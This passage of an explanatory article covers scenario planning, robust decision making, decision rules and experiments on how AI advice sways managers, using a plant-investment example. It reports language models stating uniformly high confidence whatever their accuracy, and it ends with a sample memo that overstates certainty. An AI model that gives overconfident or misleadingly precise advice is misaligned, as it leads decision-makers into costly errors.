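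*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects five criteria from the scenario-planning literature. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the organisation's concerns, and should challenge its expectations. The set should also be differentiated, meaning that the scenarios differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

For a decision, a stricter test of relevance is whether a future changes which option is best or how bad a mistake would be. The two strong-demand futures pass this test, since waiting costs the firm $45.5m in one and $500m in the other. If strong demand from exports and strong demand from home sales led to the same payoffs, they would not pass as separate futures. They might still deserve separate entries if their different causes would give the firm different warning signs.

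A consistent narrative doesn't combine events such as a deep recession and record sales of a luxury product unless it explains how both could happen. Planning workshops usually produce three to five narratives, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues. A computer can test an option against thousands of futures, but a board can discuss only a few, so an analysis that large has to end by grouping the futures.

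### The Bank of England's experiment

People disagree about whether futures should come with probabilities, and the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has publicly tried several approaches. For years it published a fan chart, which shows the most likely path of inflation surrounded by shaded bands of probability. After the Bank and other central banks made large errors in predicting inflation, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

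Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended publishing selected alternative scenarios next to the central forecast and giving the central forecast less emphasis. One reason was that the forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, which the Bank's rate-setting committee did not necessarily believe. He also suggested different kinds of scenario for different purposes, such as comparing policies, testing the effect of an outside shock and exploring what would happen if a key assumption about the economy were wrong. He wrote that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and "should be eliminated", as quoted in MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations.

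In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank went further than Bernanke had asked and published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. In scenario A, the rise in energy prices was short-lived and did not spread to wages and other prices. In B, energy prices stayed higher for longer, and the rise spread modestly. In C, energy prices rose sharply and stayed high, and the rise spread much more.

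Two months later, Alan Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, made the case for the omitted forecast in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He accepted that scenarios avoid the false precision of a single path, but argued that households and firms cannot learn from them which path is most likely, and that others will tell them if the central bank does not. He added that analysts build each scenario as a departure from some baseline, so the baseline exists even when nobody publishes it.

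Taylor also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people tend to treat the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as the forecast. In April they would have picked Scenario B, but when Taylor reconstructed the forecast that the Bank's usual method would have produced, it lay between A and B. Scenario C was at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices, as judged from the options market. Taylor proposes varying the number of scenarios and giving some guidance on their probabilities.

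Bank staff then estimated how much weight to give each scenario (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *Making scenarios add up*). They used a survey of UK firms to get a reference probability distribution for inflation one year ahead. They treated each scenario as a distribution too, and calculated which weighted mixture of the three came closest to the reference. B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. The mixture covered 99% of the risks in each part of the reference distribution they examined. Without C, coverage fell to 87–89%.

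The calculation is a good check for gaps. The article concludes that all three scenarios were needed, but A's near-zero weight suggests that it contributed little on this measure. The weights also depend on the reference. Taylor describes A as reasonably central, yet it gets almost no weight when the firms' answers are the reference. When Brignone and colleagues applied the calculation to interest rates, with market prices as the reference, C's weight rose to two fifths. A reader who saw only "scenario A: 2%" would not know that the figure was based on a survey of firms.

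By July the Bank of England was publishing a central projection again. In November, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put two scenarios beside it, one with much higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. It illustrated that interest rates might be materially higher in the first scenario, while in the second they might be much the same as in the central projection at first and lower later. This comparison is useful because it shows that the committee could postpone the question of weaker demand. Former committee members still support using scenarios, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

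The plant's managers can use only part of this approach, because they will sign one contract, while the committee meets every few weeks and can reverse a quarter-point rise. Unlike the committee, they have no public whose expectations they want to steady. They also have no survey or options market for their product from which to derive weights.

Under deep uncertainty, an adviser can best use probability to show where the decision changes. Building is better than dropping the project if the chance of success is above one third, and better than the pilot if it is above about 74%. Calculating these break-even points requires no estimate of demand, and they give a sales director who feels sure of success a specific claim to defend. If a client still wants a probability for each future, the adviser should name its source, as in "finance's list of launches implies 30%".

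The three April scenarios changed both the size of the energy shock and how strongly it spread to wages and prices, so readers could not tell which caused the differences between them. In the speech, Taylor added the other six combinations of low, medium and high. How strongly the shock spread made little difference to inflation in the first year, but the paths separated in the second and third. An adviser can do the same check in a spreadsheet before deciding which few combinations to show.

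### Robust decision making, step by step

A robust option does acceptably well across many futures, though it may be best in none. Robust decision making, first developed at RAND, is a method for finding such an option. RAND describes it as a repeated cycle that involves the people affected by the decision. Lempert says it aims for better decisions rather than better predictions. The method applies to the plant as follows.

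1. **Propose options.** Suppose the managers begin with only two, building now and waiting a year.
2. **Run each option across many futures.** The adviser varies the uncertain inputs and records every result. The example has only three futures, but in a real case the construction cost, the plant's worth and the date of a rival's entry could each take many values.
3. **Find the conditions under which each option fails.** The managers first have to say what failure means. If it means losing more than $50m, building fails whenever the finished plant is worth less than $350m. If it also means earning nothing from a strong market, waiting fails when demand is strong and the rival enters.
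4. **Add options that deal with those failures.** The pilot limits the loss under weak demand to $30m and keeps the rival out. The new option then goes through steps 2 and 3 like the others.
5. **Name signposts.** A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that should reopen or trigger a decision. For a firm that waits, the rival's application for a building permit could be one. For a firm that runs the pilot, it could be the share of customers who reorder within six months.

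The third step is to ask what would have to happen for this plant to be worth less than $350m. This replaces the question of how likely weak demand is, which nobody can answer, with one that people can at least discuss. When there are thousands of futures, software searches for a short description that fits most of the failures. A simple description will miss some failures and include some successes, but an exact one may be too complicated to use.

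Signposts help only if the firm has time to act after seeing them. If the rival could open within three months of applying for its permit and the firm's own plant would take two years, the managers would see the application too late to open first.

### The Colorado River

The method's best-known application is to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. Agreements made in 1922 and 1944 promise 15 million acre-feet of its water a year to seven US states and another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The climate is warming, and nobody knows how much water the river will carry in fifty years.

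In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, began a study of the basin up to 2060. They took river flows from historical records, older evidence such as tree rings, and climate models, then combined these flows with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This produced 23,508 futures. A computer model of 12 reservoirs then simulated each future month by month.

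The study first had to define failure. For the lower basin, failure meant that Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. For the upper basin, it meant sending less than 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year downstream, averaged over ten years.

Under the existing rules, both the upper and lower basins failed in many futures. The lower basin was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet and flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. Analysts had seen such conditions in the historical record, but the upper basin's main vulnerability appeared only in projections of declining supply.

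The participants then put together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation on farms. One favoured reliable supply and another favoured the environment. The third included every measure from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. The fourth is useful when people disagree about values, because it shows which measures both sides would accept.

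Each portfolio adapted to changing conditions instead of following a fixed building programme. In the simulation, a manager checked three signposts every year: the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell (the other large reservoir), and the flow over the previous five years. When they fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next measure on a list ordered by cost-effectiveness. A later analysis showed that the choice of threshold can determine whether the measures work. In one future, the same measures kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet when triggered earlier but not when triggered later.

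Aggressive measures could reduce the basin's vulnerabilities by perhaps half, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River*. Even a robust strategy therefore left considerable risk, and the states learned from the study roughly which conditions would still cause it to fail.

Later work has automated the search for options. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* describes an algorithm that generates thousands of operating policies for Lake Mead, varying and recombining the better ones, then tests them under several futures for supply and use. Planners are also using these methods for the rules that apply after 2026. According to slides published by CWEMF (2024), a California water-modelling forum, they sample a wide range of river flows without deciding beforehand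 how likely each is, then mark each future as favourable or not, for example by whether Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet for thirty years.

The share of favourable futures should not be read as a probability. Prairie (2021) explains why in *Changing Climate*, a talk by a planner on the river. The percentage depends on which collection of river flows the modellers used and how full the reservoirs were at the start, and nobody can know the true probabilities in a changing climate. The plant example has the same problem. Building earns at least $400m in two of the three futures, which gives it a score of 67%. If the adviser split weak demand into "the product disappoints" and "a recession", building would earn that much in two of four futures, and its score would drop to 50% without any new evidence.

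### What AI adds

Preparing for the simulation is slow because analysts have to interview the people concerned, turn what they say into a model and write code for it. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow in which ChatGPT 5.2 Instant makes the first draft. ChatGPT turns a plain description of the problem into a list of variables, goals and uncertainties, describes the problem from the viewpoints of different parties, combines these viewpoints into a single model and writes the program. A person checks the result of each of these four steps.

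They tried it on two invented problems. In one, a town gains from industry but will permanently ruin its lake if pollution passes a threshold. In the other, which they described once in full and once briefly, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market. They ran each of the three cases four times. The first step needed an average of 0.8 corrections when the description was full and 4.5 when it was brief. Combining the viewpoints needed none. The code needed 1.3 to 2.5 corrections, and its errors were dangerous because a program can run without crashing and still be wrong. In the market problem, for instance, the code did not fully accept bids at the market price when supply exceeded demand.

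The full description contained eight deeply uncertain quantities about how competitors would set their prices. Given the brief description, the model identified none of them in its first draft, which is unsurprising because that description left them out. This result is the most relevant to business advice because managers' requests are usually brief. Pei and colleagues could supply the missing quantities because they had written the full description, but a manager may not know what is missing.

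Their scoring also discouraged the model from adding uncertainties that were not in the description. They corrected it when it treated possible long-term shifts in some fixed quantities as deep uncertainties. They also preferred the Instant version to the more deliberate Thinking version, partly because Thinking kept adding components that the description did not include. This made sense for reproducing a known model, but in a real decision an added component might represent a rival that everyone had forgotten.

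*Polyscene* builds futures with a planning program, software that searches for sequences of actions under fixed rules. The analyst describes the starting situation, the possible events, and what each party wants. The analyst also specifies the drivers, which are the few facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program returns one story for each combination of these values it can reach within a set number of events. It rejects stories in which a party acts without a motive, an event is unconnected to the rest, or a situation breaks a stated rule. It does not rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar ones get no priority.

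Abdelwahed and colleagues tested it on relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowing up to five events. The 15 pairs of countries allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. The program returned eight stories, in which five of the pairs went to war. These included all three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time, although anyone who followed the news in 2021 would also have done better than random. In a second test, on shipping routes, the stories for the Suez Canal included both the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea. They did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024, which were the costly part for a manufacturer.

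The researchers designed and tested the program after these events, so hindsight may have helped them choose the rules. The search is also only as complete as the analyst's description. In their worked example, based on the 1973 oil embargo, the program would reject the embargo as implausible if the analyst omitted that the oil producers wanted one. Likewise, if an adviser described the plant's rival but gave it no reason to enter, none of the stories would include its entry. And because every story has to challenge expectations, the program leaves out the outcome the organisation already expects, which somebody has to add back before the stories are used for a decision.

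### Asking the same model again

Asking one language model for a future twenty times would be simpler, but neither study tests whether this produces twenty different futures. There is reason to doubt it, because all the answers come from the same probability distribution. Anything rare in one answer will probably appear in few of the twenty. If the model mentions a particular rival in 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of twenty includes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With a hundred answers the chance rises to 87%, but someone then has to find the two or so that mention the rival. More repetitions will not help if the model never generates that rival.

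Futures that are worded differently can also be the same in substance. Twenty stories with different company names and headlines may all describe strong demand and no new competitors. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research showing that stories written by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. Pei and colleagues suggest reducing the randomness of a model's answers to make its work more stable, but this would presumably make its futures more alike, and an adviser needs both stability and variety.

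An adviser can measure how varied its stories are by recording the final value of every driver and the ranking of the options in each story, then counting the distinct combinations. For the plant, every story would fall into one of the three columns of the payoff table. If a column stays empty, the adviser should start from the missing combination and work out how it could come about. Other models, and people in sales and finance, may provide drivers that the adviser missed.

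### Four rules for choosing

Once the payoffs are in a table, the managers still need a way to choose, and reasonable rules disagree.

**Expected value** requires a probability p of strong demand and a probability q that the rival enters a strong market if the firm waits. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, building is worth $125m, waiting $159m and the pilot $197m. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, building is worth $425m, waiting $368m and the pilot $379m, so building has the highest expected value. A firm whose staff put p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 could use either pair of probabilities.

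**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −$250m for building, −$30m for the pilot and zero for waiting, so the firm waits. The rule requires no probabilities, but it considers only each option's worst result. Waiting avoids a possible loss of $30m but gives up $424.5m in the future where the rival enters.

**Minimax regret** compares each option with what the firm could have had. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. The firm chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best possible results in the three futures are $500m, $500m and zero, which gives these regrets in millions of dollars:

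| Option | Strong, no rival | Strong, rival enters | Weak | Largest regret | Largest regret if the adviser omits the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Wait a year | 45.5 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 45.5 |
| Run the pilot | 75.5 | 75.5 | 30 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

This rule ranks building above waiting, the reverse of maximin. The pilot ranks above both, with a largest regret of only $75.5m.

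The last column shows how much the recommendation depends on which futures are included. Without the rival, waiting has the smallest regret of the three options and building has the largest. An adviser that left out this one future would reverse the recommendation, even though every number in its table was correct. Maximin would not reveal the mistake, since it favours waiting with or without the rival.

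Minimax regret can also rank the same options differently when another option is added, even one that ranks last. Suppose the firm could also expand an old product, gaining $300m if demand for the new one is weak and losing $100m if it is strong. The largest regret is then $550m for building, $500m for waiting and $600m for the old product. Adding the old product therefore moves waiting ahead of building. The pilot still ranks first, with a largest regret of $330m. An adviser that uses the rule should therefore say which options it compared.

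**Satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting a standard and accepting any option that meets it. If the managers want to lose no more than $50m in any future and to earn at least $400m whenever demand is strong, only the pilot qualifies. If they refuse to risk any loss, they can wait or drop the project. If they insist on $450m from a strong market, they have to build. This rule is the closest to how robust decision making defines failure, and it makes clear that the choice depends mostly on the standard.

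The firm can also apply the cautious rule to expected values over its range for p, 0.3 to 0.9. The lowest expected value is −$25m for building and $106m for the pilot. For waiting it is zero, if the rival's probability of entry could be as high as 1. The firm would then choose the pilot, whereas under maximin on the raw payoffs it would wait. The results differ because using the raw payoffs amounts to assuming that weak demand might be certain, while even the finance department gives strong demand a 30% chance. An adviser that cannot defend a single probability should still use the range.

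### When the model supplies the probabilities

DeLLMa, short for "decision-making large language model assistant", instead produces a single recommendation. The language model lists the unknown factors that affect the decision and estimates how likely each of their possible states is. It then judges how well each possible result serves the user's goal, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. In tests on several realistic decisions, DeLLMa was up to 40% more accurate than competing methods. Asking a model directly what to do gave poor results, especially as the problems became more complicated.

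Those results are a good reason to make an adviser work in explicit steps that people can inspect. They are less relevant to the plant, because accuracy can be tested only on decisions whose best answer is known. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the procedure would recommend the pilot, at $243m against $200m for building. With p = 0.8 and the same q, it would recommend building, at $350m against $334m for the pilot. Both values of p lie within the range that the firm's staff dispute, so a $400m commitment would depend on which one the model happened to write down.

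Listing the unknown factors and calculating expected values, as DeLLMa does, is still worthwhile, but the adviser can calculate across the whole range and report where the answer changes.

### What the client has to decide

An adviser can settle anything that follows from the facts and the arithmetic, such as whether each future is consistent, what each option earns in it, and where the ranking of the options changes. It can also eliminate options. Waiting earns at least as much as dropping the project in all three futures and more in one, so the managers can rule out dropping it for now, whichever decision rule they prefer.

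The choice of decision rule depends on what the firm can bear and what its owners want. A loss of $250m might bankrupt a family company, so its owners would sensibly look at the worst case first. Investors who own shares in a hundred such companies might prefer each to maximise expected value, since gains in some will make up for losses in others. A chief executive who expects to be judged with hindsight has a personal reason to minimise regret, which the owners may not share. The adviser cannot determine from market research whose interest should prevail.

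The same holds for goals that money doesn't capture. Pei and colleagues instruct the model to keep several goals separate rather than merge them into one weighted score. This is sensible for an adviser too, because choosing the weights would settle a dispute between, say, the founder and the lenders without either noticing.

Even if the client chooses the decision rule, the adviser should still make a recommendation. Models often endorse both options when a choice is hard, and presenting a list of four rules could have the same effect. The adviser can ask in advance how large a loss the firm could survive. If nobody answers, it can recommend the pilot, explain that this limits the loss to $30m and the largest regret to $75.5m, and add that a firm unwilling to risk even $30m should wait. The managers can then disagree with the rule behind the recommendation without redoing the analysis.

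### Is robustness only caution?

A sceptic may object that calling an option "robust" makes timidity sound respectable and hides how much the firm pays for protection against futures that will mostly never happen. The objection is partly right. The pilot earns $75.5m less than building if demand is strong, and an analyst who dislikes risk can make almost any bold plan fail by setting a strict enough standard or inventing enough disasters.

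But the rules do not all favour caution. If the only options are building and waiting, minimax regret leads the firm to spend $400m that it cannot recover, because missing a strong market would cost it more than building for a weak one. Whether the analysis favours action depends on whether the futures include the harm done by inaction. A set that contained weak demand, a construction overrun and a new tax but no rival would bias the analysis towards caution. Asking which future would make the firm regret each option, including waiting, corrects this bias.

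Supporters of expected value can still reply, as Savage would, that any choice implies some probabilities, so the managers might as well state theirs. The adviser can help by reporting the probabilities at which the best option changes, which it can calculate without knowing how likely each future is. A manager who believes that strong demand is 85% likely, and can say why, should vote to build.

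## Wording the advice for the people who decide

Managers will read the memo, not the analysis behind it, so the memo's wording determines how much of the uncertainty they learn about. In surveys such as Charter's, many executives say they trust AI more than themselves. Experiments can show what people do when the advice is wrong.

### The Nvidia experiment

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Everyone saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

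*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the discussion groups became less likely to. Decimals are only a weak sign of the overconfidence that the researchers infer from them. Clements found little evidence that professional forecasters round more when they feel less certain, and a manager may have copied the decimals from ChatGPT's reply.

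The accuracy result is narrow too. All the forecasts were for one share, one month ahead, so they tended to be too high or too low together. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the same extra $5.11 would have looked like good judgment. The version of ChatGPT used had no live market data. The two groups also differed both in whether they used AI and in whether they talked with colleagues. Nobody used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer with colleagues, which is roughly what the study recommends.

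The rise in optimism may come from the models' use of past returns. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, reports that models rely heavily on these when asked to rank shares by expected return, and that changing the prompt helps only a little. Live data may not solve the problem either. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (2026) examined 2,845 forecasts of whether large technology-heavy shares would rise or fall, all made by Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web. The agent's accuracy was no better than chance over a week, a month or a quarter, and its outlook followed the mood of its sources.

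An adviser on the plant could make the same mistake by reading a year of optimistic trade press and reporting a high probability of strong demand. If the memo lists the sources behind that probability, a manager at least has a way to notice the mistake.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

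Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On randomly chosen puzzles, the researchers had it give the obvious wrong answer confidently, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the results were:

| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

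Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong too, presumably often in the same way. The drop of 14 percentage points in correct answers is a better measure. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

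In another of their experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, while the other participants rejected it 20% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The plant's managers will have a lot of money at stake, but they won't learn whether they were right until the plant has been running for some time.

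People who consult AI also become less willing to say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with AI advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence nearly doubled.

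The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use. For a board, it is more worrying that people who saw the AI's advice said "I don't know" less often. This happened whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested, and the effect shrank but did not disappear when they earned money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. If a memo gives a probability of strong demand, the managers may never admit that nobody knows how likely strong demand is.

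AI advice can lower people's confidence. In an experiment published in August 2026, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School asked 440 people to predict how much money another player had given them. Each participant made a prediction, rated their confidence in it and then saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*). Their confidence then fell, and it fell further among people who rejected the estimate.

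A likely reason for the difference is that these participants had committed to an answer before they met disagreement, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had an answer. But every group in the August experiment received advice, so people might have lost some confidence merely from being asked twice. The advice was also scripted, and the task was a game about sharing money.

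Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Managers should use a memo the same way, keeping their own view where they have good reason to. It would help if each manager wrote down an estimate of demand before reading the adviser's, but this is not always enough. The executives in the Nvidia experiment did so and still became more optimistic.

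### More considerations, no clear gain in foresight

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a strategic decision. The final sample was 348 people who had held positions with responsibility for business strategy. Each watched videos from two startups that had sought funding on Kickstarter in 2023, listed the pros and cons of both, and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. The startup selling a water-filter bottle did well, and the one selling a charging device failed. Some participants had a chatbot, and some had only three minutes for each startup.

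| Share who picked the successful startup | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. But with only 71 to 105 people in each cell, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points. It also used only one pair of startups, and the chatbot could draw only on what was in the videos. The experiment therefore failed to find a benefit but did not show that there is none.

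Without a time limit, participants who used the chatbot covered 9.4 kinds of consideration across the two startups, such as costs and ease of imitation, while those working alone covered 4.1. The chatbot users also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis. A manager who feels no ownership of an analysis will probably struggle to defend it to the lenders or to notice when it no longer applies. An adviser that lists every risk it can identify may therefore leave managers with more to read and no better idea of what matters.

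### Do clients punish doubt?

Advisers have a commercial reason to sound certain, because a client may prefer a competitor who does. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested for this preference in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They separated how sure the adviser sounds from how much uncertainty the advice contains, which earlier research had mixed up.

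Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, stated a probability or called one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who acknowledged uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception: people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

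For the plant, this distinction suggests that the adviser should say "Run the pilot first. Based on the evidence, the chance of strong demand is anywhere from 30% to 90%" rather than "We are not sure, but a pilot might be worth considering." With the first wording, the adviser admits at least as much ignorance but sounds sure of what it does know.

People may like an adviser and still ignore the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people followed it. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a forecast and then saw another one, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points for two football teams, while others saw the same best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were at least slightly more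 likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, and in several the difference was statistically significant.

These results remove much of the commercial excuse for false certainty, though they come mostly from sports forecasts with small bonuses. The ranges in those forecasts came from past data or betting odds. A client may find the plant's range harder to accept because it comes from a dispute between two departments and includes a loss.

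In the studies, people followed advice more often when it included a range, regardless of the advice's quality. Qin and Andriushchenko found that language models often give ranges that are too narrow, and such a range could make bad advice more persuasive.

Advisers may also benefit from varying their confidence. Palmeira and Heath, in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people treat variation in an adviser's confidence across several predictions as a sign of expertise. An adviser could even seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. In a memo on the plant, an agent can say that it is certain about the break-even probability, fairly sure about the construction schedule and ignorant about demand, which is accurate and apparently also persuasive.

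Too little trust is also a danger. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports that people use good advice less than they should, especially when it comes from the best advisers. They accept that the adviser knows more in general, but too often decide that the case at hand is an exception. If the adviser has shown that the pilot is better than dropping the project at every probability the two departments consider possible, it should say so plainly.

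### How AI hedging changes reliance

Experiments with AI advisers complicate the advice to sound confident. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted and agreed with it less, and their own answers were more accurate. This wording made human advisers unpopular in Gaertig and Simmons's studies, but here it helped people avoid the tool's mistakes.

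The two findings are compatible because one is about what people like and the other is about what helps them. A blanket "I'm not sure" makes readers more careful about everything, which is useful when they can check the answer, as these participants could by following links. But the plant's managers can't look up future demand, so they need to know which part of the memo to distrust.

Showing exactly which parts of an answer are uncertain is harder than it seems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displaying an AI's uncertainty for each word or part of a word, for each relation between facts in the answer, and once for the whole answer. The word-by-word display made people agree with the AI more, but did not make them better at detecting its errors. The two coarser displays made people less confident in their own final answers. With the display for each relation, people also clicked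 fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the displayed uncertainty instead.

Any well-organised memo can lead managers to assume that the adviser's list of uncertainties is complete. Naming the two departments' lists of launches gives someone specific documents to check, which a coloured marker or a confidence score does not.

The AI's stated confidence also has to vary with how likely it is to be right, or the reader learns nothing from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that people make better decisions when an AI's confidence distinguishes well between its right and wrong answers. By default, models often fail at this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

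### Likelihood and strength of evidence

In ordinary speech, "confidence" can mean that an event is likely or that the evidence is good, and one can be true without the other. Insurers' extensive records support the judgment that a serious fire in the plant's first year is very unlikely. Strong demand is very likely if one trusts the sales department's list, but there is little evidence to support that list. If a memo expresses "low confidence" in a fire, the reader can't tell whether fires are rare or nobody has studied them.

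Researchers on science communication make a similar distinction. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) uses "direct" uncertainty for uncertainty about an estimate itself. Uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind the estimate is often called indirect uncertainty.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree, and the IPCC instructs them not to treat that level as a probability. If they can't justify a probability, they can report the evidence and the agreement alone, and an adviser on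 the plant needs to be able to do the same.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, also separates likelihood from confidence. It defines seven bands of likelihood and requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, such as the quality of their sources. It forbids them to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," which is easy to misread.

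The two organisations define the same words differently:

| Chance of the event | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

A reader used to one scale will misunderstand a memo that uses the other without identifying it. For the plant, the probability range of 0.3 to 0.9 runs from "unlikely" to "very likely" on both scales, so no single word on either describes it.

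Readers without a scale disagree even more. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers can still misunderstand probability words when the definitions are published. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities the words in sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Even when readers could consult the definitions, they tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean less than 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

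People also combine words differently from numbers, averaging two advisers' percentages but treating a second "likely" as extra support. The subtitle of a paper by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig, listed by ExpertFile, summarises the difference: "60% and 60% Is 60%, but Likely and Likely Is Very Likely". If two AI advisers read the same industry report and both call strong demand "likely", a board could become more certain without any new evidence.

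An AI adviser may mean something different by words like "very likely" than its readers do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models and people use words for uncertainty differently. The simplest remedy is to give the number or range beside the word, then describe the evidence in a separate sentence.

### Two memos on the plant

Both of the following memos could be based on the same spreadsheet. The first reads well but leaves out nearly everything the managers would need to challenge it.

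> We recommend that the board approve the $400m plant. Based on a comprehensive review of comparable launches and industry reports, we estimate a 61.4% probability of strong demand and an expected net value of $210.5m. The downside is manageable, and the plant would retain substantial value even in a weaker market. Building now would secure the market before competitors can respond, whereas waiting a year could put it at risk. As with any investment, returns could vary. We are highly confident in this recommendation and suggest signing the construction contract this month.

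The second gives a recommendation that is just as firm, but about a different action.

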